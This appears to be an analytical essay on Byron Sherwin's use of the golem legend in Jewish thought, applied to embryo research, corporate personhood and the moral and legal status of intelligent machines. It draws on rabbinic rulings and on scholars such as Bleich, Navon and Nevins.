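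Bleich also asks whether Ashkenazi's ruling permits the destruction of embryos outside the womb. Two rabbis, Moshe Sternbuch and Chaim David Halevy, had already permitted it without citing any source. Sternbuch's reason was that an embryo in a dish cannot develop unless somebody implants it, and will otherwise perish by itself. Bleich thinks that Ashkenazi's responsum is the source they might have cited, but he does not accept it, since in his view Genesis 9:6 excludes nobody from protection. He also points out that Ashkenazi had a more basic explanation for Zeira's act, because he concluded that a golem lacks the status of a Jew or a human being for other purposes too. (This supports Sherwin's reading of the responsum more than Bleich's earlier article did.)

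Bleich's best argument concerns a child grown for nine months in a laboratory incubator, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. If only beings formed in a womb had protection, anyone could kill this person with impunity at any age, a conclusion Bleich calls "certainly counterintuitive". Sherwin can hardly dismiss the case as fantasy, since he lists artificial wombs among possible future developments. The example defeats a rule based on the womb alone, but it does not affect Sternbuch's reasoning, which depends on whether the embryo can develop and not on where it began.

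Rabbinic rulings on embryos support Sherwin's position more than the golem does. The Talmud calls an embryo "mere water" until the fortieth day of pregnancy, and several later authorities concluded that destroying it before then is permitted or only a minor offence. Others disagreed, including Moshe Feinstein, who held that for Jews the prohibition applies from the start. Samuel Wosner ruled that a Jew may not break the Sabbath to save an unimplanted embryo because so few survive, though he added that the ruling might change as techniques improved. In a later letter he permitted the destruction of surplus embryos. Sherwin's conclusion about surplus embryos therefore has respectable support in Jewish law.

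Sherwin's condition of a serious purpose has less support. In Jewish law, the duty to save a life overrides most prohibitions, but Bleich limits this to an identifiable danger and a treatment that is known to work or has good reason behind it. Basic research does not qualify, and a scientist may not break the Sabbath to look for a cure for cancer. So if Jewish law forbids destroying an embryo, the hope of a cure does not lift the ban. Sherwin's condition also reverses Ashkenazi's reasoning that Zeira should have spared Rava's man if the man had a use. Sherwin makes an embryo's usefulness a reason for destroying it.

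Bleich is not persuaded by the argument that leftover embryos will die anyway. He compares the researcher to a transplant surgeon who takes the heart of a man whom a hired assassin is about to kill. The comparison works only if an embryo has something like the man's right to life, which Sherwin denies.

### Corporations

Sherwin's argument about corporations also begins with a definition:

1. A golem is an artificial person, a person without a soul.
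2. Anglo-American law has defined a corporation in the same way since William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*.
3. Ashkenazi held that a golem should not have the legal status and protections of a natural person.
4. Courts should therefore not give corporations the rights of natural persons.

Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, did call corporations artificial persons. He also said they have no soul, but not as part of that definition. He took the remark from an earlier judge, Edward Coke, to explain why the church cannot excommunicate a corporation.

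Sherwin traces the problem to 1886, when the US Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, a tax case. Before the lawyers argued it, the Chief Justice announced that all the justices believed the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee applied to corporations. The written opinion rested on other grounds, but later decisions adopted this view and gave corporations further rights. Sherwin sides with three justices who resisted, including Hugo Black, who argued in 1938 that the word "person" in the amendment does not include corporations, and William Rehnquist, who dissented in 1978 when the Court protected corporate spending on referendum campaigns.

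The third is Louis Brandeis, who compared large corporations to a Frankenstein monster in his 1933 dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, which Sherwin miscites as *Lee v. Liggett*. Florida had imposed a special tax on chain stores, and the majority struck part of it down. Brandeis argued that a state that grants the privilege of incorporation may attach conditions to it. His argument supports Sherwin's wish to control corporations, but it does not require denying that they are legal persons.

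Sherwin thinks that these rights have let corporations override the rights of human beings while escaping punishment for their crimes. According to Rubin, he says in the book that corporations now effectively have all the constitutional and legal rights of natural persons. That is an exaggeration, because corporations cannot vote, and the Supreme Court has denied them the privilege against self-incrimination since 1906. Courts can also convict them of crimes, though they cannot imprison them. Rubin points out that the chapter uses a spurious quotation from Abraham Lincoln and culminates in the part played by I. G. Farben, the German chemical company, in the Holocaust. But I. G. Farben did not get its power from the Fourteenth Amendment.

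The main weakness in Sherwin's argument is its use of the word "person". Ashkenazi asked whether a manufactured man could count among ten Jews at prayer. In corporate law, a person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and calling a company a person does not imply that it has a soul. In *Taking Personhood Seriously*, a study centred on Delaware corporate law, Raz (2023) describes personhood as a "legal degree of freedom" that can lead to a practically unlimited range of results. On that view, a court can let a company sue over a broken contract without giving it freedom of religion. Sherwin may well be right that American courts have given corporations too many rights, but he would have to show this for each right separately, and a ruling about prayer does not help with that.

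Rabbi Jack Moline also compares corporations to golems, but he uses the golem as a metaphor for what courts do to corporations. He was writing about the Supreme Court case over Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners, the Green family, objected on religious grounds to paying for some of their employees' contraceptives. Moline calls the rhetoric that gives a corporation the characteristics of a citizen "the mud and magic that produce a golem". He doesn't derive a legal status from the comparison, so he doesn't need to rely on Ashkenazi.

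A golem does resemble a corporation in some ways. Rubin reports Sherwin's observation that words both create and undo a golem, and that a corporation likewise has only the powers the law gives it. Sherwin concludes that a state may dissolve a corporation that has become destructive or outlived its purpose, just as a maker may destroy a golem. This is the safest of his analogies because a corporation has no life or feelings of its own, so dissolving it does not wrong it, though it may hurt employees and creditors. However, American states can already dissolve companies that abuse their charters, so the analogy illustrates this power but is not needed to justify it.

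Sherwin himself would go further and stop treating corporations even as artificial persons, because he thinks courts have blurred the line between artificial and natural persons too badly. But he called a corporation a golem because it was an artificial person. If corporations are not persons of any kind, Ashkenazi's ruling about an artificial man no longer applies to them under Sherwin's own definition.

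In a passage quoted by The Forward, Sherwin argues that considering a corporation as a person "creates an unnecessary legal fiction". He proposes that the law treat corporations as partnerships, a form well known in Jewish law, with stockholders as the partnership's creditors. He expects that the law could then hold owners and managers directly responsible for wrongdoing. This might work for managers, but it is harder to see how it would work for stockholders, since a person who lends money to a business is not ordinarily answerable for what the business does. Jewish law also does not clearly require treating a corporation as a partnership. Writers on the subject have taken at least five positions. Some treat it as a partnership, but others regard it as an independent entity that owns its own assets, so that shareholders break no religious law when the company does something forbidden.

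## Sherwin on intelligent machines

Sherwin would take away even the artificial personhood that corporations now have. He proposed giving intelligent machines a status of their own instead. In the *Zygon* article, he calls machines such as robots and computers the most common golems of our time. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), had already called the machine "the modern counterpart of the golem" in 1964. A year later, Gershom Scholem named the first computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute "Golem One".

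Sherwin also mentions a medieval legend in which the eleventh-century poet and philosopher Solomon ibn Gabirol made the first mechanical golem. Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, retell it, drawing on Sherwin's 1985 book. Ibn Gabirol built a female servant out of wood and hinges. The authorities suspected him of lewd acts with it and ordered him to take it apart.

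### A species of their own

In *Golems Among Us*, Sherwin asks why anyone should want a machine to think as people do. The computer pioneer Alan Turing and many writers after him had asked whether a machine could. Sherwin argues that parents do not expect their children to be duplicates of themselves, and he sees no reason to expect it of machines. He suggests that intelligent machines could be "a species of their own, with their own unique status", in a passage quoted by The Forward, and would let humans and machines each remain what they are. The Forward's reviewer thought this sensible and welcomed it as an end to an "overinflated philosophical parlor game".

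According to Rubin, Sherwin also opposes merging people with machines because it would surrender human autonomy and violate the way people live, physically and spiritually. He thinks the danger begins well before anyone has an implant, since people who think of themselves as machines will become more like them. This could end in the "physical and spiritual suicide" of humanity. Rubin doubts that Sherwin can maintain this position while welcoming genetic engineering, which also treats the body as material for redesign, but at the molecular scale.

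Sherwin's demand that makers keep their golems under control also applies to machines. Makers owe this duty to other people, and it is much less clear what anyone owes the machine.

Sherwin gives no rule for how to treat a machine. He does not say whether its owner may switch it off at will or damage it for amusement. The closest he comes is a remark, in his discussion of corporations, that people may destroy a golem that has become destructive or outlived its purpose. By that standard, they could switch off a dangerous or obsolete robot. The remark does not cover machines that are harmless and still useful, and it does not limit what an owner may do to a machine short of destroying it. Even if Sherwin meant to protect useful machines, they would lose that protection once they stopped being useful. The protection would therefore not be for the machine's own sake and would not amount to moral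 status.

A status between person and object can set definite rules. In Jewish law, for example, people may own animals and put them to work but may not abuse them. Emden classed the golem as an animal, and Goltz and colleagues report that some scholars compare people's duties to golems with their duties to animals. Sherwin could have made the same comparison for machines, but he would then have had to say which machines can suffer, which is much harder to tell with a computer than with an animal.

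Sherwin's idea of a separate status is also hard to reconcile with Leiner's view of golems. Goltz and colleagues quote Leiner, from Sherwin's 1985 book, as saying that an intelligent golem would have the legal status of a true man and could even count in a minyan. In 2007 Sherwin cites Leiner again and asks whether our golems will evolve into humans, as Adam did, or into Frankenstein monsters, but he doesn't answer. If Leiner was right, "let machines remain machines" cannot apply to every machine, because a sufficiently intelligent one would be a man, and its maker would have no right to keep it as a servant.

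Leiner's view, as Grossman (2024) sets it out in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, includes a condition that might exclude computers. Leiner thought that the humanity of an artificial man depends on the righteousness of its maker. Only a person wholly without sin could make a complete man, and even Rava had not reached that level. Engineers at a technology company presumably have not reached it either, so their computers would not qualify. But Sherwin reports Leiner's conclusion without this condition, and he could not easily restore it, because he never requires modern makers to be as pious as the earlier ones.

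### When the artificial man answers

Rabbi Zeira recognized that Rava's man was artificial because the man did not answer him. Programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer fluently, so silence no longer identifies an artificial being. The easiest explanation of why Rabbi Zeira could destroy the man, that he could not speak, does not apply to these programs. The speaking golem, which the older rabbis mostly treated as hypothetical, is now the ordinary case.

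Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist at the University of Maryland, anticipated this decades before *Golems Among Us*. In *Religion and the Robot*, he imagines a robot that claims to have free will and an immortal soul, and asks to convert to Judaism. He argues that science could not refute the claim about the soul, because physical means cannot detect a soul. In *Human Identity* (1977), he asks whether an intelligent being without human form or parentage could count as human, and gives an animal, a golem and a computer as examples.

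Anyone who replies that a program only imitates speech needs evidence other than the theory that it has no soul. Otherwise, an examiner could discount anyone's fluent speech and exclude whomever he likes. Zadok of Lublin discounted the speech of people in a similar way. Grossman reports that Zadok held that non-Jews lack the highest kind of soul and, since they plainly talk, described their talk as closer to the chirping of birds than to true speech.

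The most detailed recent treatment is *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025) by Mois Navon, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University. Its long list of references does not include Sherwin, and little other work from 2025 or 2026 cites him on AI. Navon starts from the statement in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. Commentators have identified this image with reason, free will, creativity and much else. Navon argues that these are all powers of the human soul. Genesis 2:7 calls the first man a "living soul", a phrase the Bible also uses of animals, but Rashi explains that the human soul has intelligence and speech as well. Navon then equates this soul with what philosophers since John Locke have called the mind, and concludes that a being is a person if it has human-level consciousness.

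Navon holds that being human also requires a human body, so a conscious machine would be a person of another species. It would have the same moral responsibilities as a human being and the same claim to protection, though it could not marry a human. Sherwin also speaks of a separate species, but he uses the phrase to deny that machines are persons.

The step from soul to consciousness is the weakest part of the argument. Navon concedes in a note that the two do not always occur together. A person in an irreversible coma may show no consciousness, yet Jewish law still treats anyone born of a human mother as having a soul. Consciousness is therefore the test only for beings that nobody gave birth to. It is also unclear whether a maker could produce a soul. Loew, Sherwin's main authority for human creativity, wrote that Rava could not give his man a speaking soul. Meir Abulafia, a medieval commentator,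 thought that God would supply one if the maker were perfectly righteous. Turing gave his religious critics a similar answer in 1950, writing that people who build thinking machines would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Navon reads Zeira's attempt at conversation as a test for personhood, and compares it with Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if someone can converse with it without identifying it as a machine. But he accepts that language models have shown such a test to be inadequate for consciousness, so he offers two explanations for Zeira's reliance on it. Zeira may have perceived by supernatural means whether the man had the potential for speech. Or he may have already known, as Leiner thought, that his colleagues had made the man, and spoken to him only to make sure. Navon adds, citing the contemporary rabbi Asher Weiss, that the command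 to return to dust would have done nothing to a real human being.

Nobody today can use either method. The remark about the command also undermines Navon's inference that Zeira must have tested the man for personhood because a pious rabbi would not risk murder. If the command was harmless to real people, Zeira could give it without risking murder.

Navon calls Ashkenazi's requirement of a human mother anomalous. He cites Weiss, who found no precedent for it and wrote, about laboratory-grown meat, that how a thing came to be is irrelevant to its status. But Navon's notes name three later rabbis who repeated the requirement, so it was not quite as isolated as this suggests. Navon also believes that Ashkenazi would have accepted a being with a human soul as a person. He bases this on Bleich's suggestion about golems that can reason, which Bleich himself said nobody could demonstrate.

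Navon gives the practical rules that Sherwin leaves out. He asks people to treat machines without minds decently. Exodus forbids steps up to the altar, so that nobody climbing them exposes himself to the stones. The stones feel nothing, and a midrash explains that the rule teaches people to respect one another. Navon thinks people should treat humanlike programs considerately for the same reason, to protect their own character. He would not call such programs persons, because he fears people would then give up human relationships for one-sided ones, or even sacrifice human beings for humanoids.

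Sherwin applies the principle in Jewish law that people must resolve doubts about biblical prohibitions strictly. The prohibitions on murder and inflicting pain are biblical, so if there is reasonable doubt whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it as a full person. Its owner would not be allowed to hurt it at will, or presumably to destroy it.

This rule is clear but hard to apply. Navon grants that no existing test settles whether a machine is conscious, so some doubt may always remain, and he does not say how much is reasonable. It can also be unclear which course is stricter. If a rescuer can save either a human being or a machine that may be conscious, treating the two as equals puts someone who is certainly a person at risk for the sake of something that may not be one.

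### Three criteria and three beings

Navon draws on John Loike and Moshe Tendler, who in 2003 found three criteria for being human in Jewish legal sources: formation in or birth from a human, moral intelligence, and the ability to have offspring with a human. They conjecture that any one of these is enough. Perlow, in *Defining the Human Species*, traces the first to Ashkenazi's reading of Sanhedrin 57b. But Ashkenazi held that the ban on bloodshed protects only a being formed in a womb, whereas Loike and Tendler treat the womb as one of several ways to qualify as human. Moral intelligence is the ability to tell good from evil, not a high IQ. Some authorities include free will, and it may also include speech. The last criterion comes from the Talmud's assumption that only humans can reproduce with humans.

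| | Formed in or born of a human | Moral intelligence | Offspring with a human | Ashkenazi's result | Sherwin's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rava's man | No | None shown | No, on the usual view of golems | Killing him is not bloodshed | A golem, not a human being |
| Cloned child carried by a woman | Yes | Develops with age | Expected in adulthood | Protected | Not stated, but presumably a person |
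| Conversing program | No | Disputed | No | Not protected | A separate status with no stated duties |

The cloned child qualifies under the first criterion. According to Navon, Loike and Tendler would also accept a clone that developed entirely in an incubator, provided that its cells came from a human. Ashkenazi's passing remark would leave that child unprotected. Sherwin raises no objection when he reports on cloning for childless people, which makes sense only if the result is a child like any other.

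The program's status depends on whether it has moral intelligence. It can explain why theft is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case. If moral intelligence requires nothing more, the program has it, and under Loike and Tendler's rule it would be human despite having no body. Navon avoids this odd result by treating moral intelligence as sufficient for personhood but not for humanity. If moral intelligence also requires free will, conversation alone cannot show that the program has it.

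Perlow considers an ape that might acquire moral intelligence from added human brain cells. She says that an intelligent ape remains an ape in Jewish law because only humans have the human soul. If this also applies to an ape that can tell good from evil, the second criterion is not enough by itself, and a program could not qualify by talking, however well. But she would count an ape as human if transplanted human cells enabled it to have a child with a human.

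Ashkenazi and Sherwin both deny the program human status. Ashkenazi's reason is that it has no mother, which would remain true however much the program improved. Sherwin's answer could change, because he never rejects Leiner's view.

### Withholding personhood

Daniel Nevins, an American Conservative rabbi, ruled on the status of machines in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), which his movement's law committee approved by eighteen votes to none. Nevins cites Sherwin's *Zygon* article to support using the golem as a model for the religious significance of technology. He rules that a machine may help a person perform a commandment, for example by bringing a ritual object, but that artificial agents "do not become humans", let alone Jews.

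Nevins knows that machines can generate speech, so he does not base this on an inability to speak. He says that they have no sense of self, obligation or guilt, and he quotes Heschel, Sherwin's teacher, who based personhood on the ability to be concerned for others. Nevins recognises that any such definition threatens the status of people who lack the ability. He replies that they still belong to a class of beings who have it. This makes membership of the human species decisive, and brings him close to defining personhood by birth, which he calls reductive. In his ruling, he does not say what people owe a machine.

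Goltz and colleagues also oppose personhood for machines, because they fear that giving machines more autonomy will leave people with less. Their objection doesn't depend on machines lacking a soul, a question they leave open. They argue that drivers who hand over one task after another to a car get used to not making decisions, so the law should keep people in control and hold them responsible. They draw a related lesson from ibn Gabirol's wooden servant, which is that the way people treat an artificial being shapes their own character, whatever they owe it.

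These are good reasons to keep people responsible for machines, but weaker reasons to deny machines legal personhood. A driver whose car drives itself loses the habit of making decisions, whatever the car's legal status.
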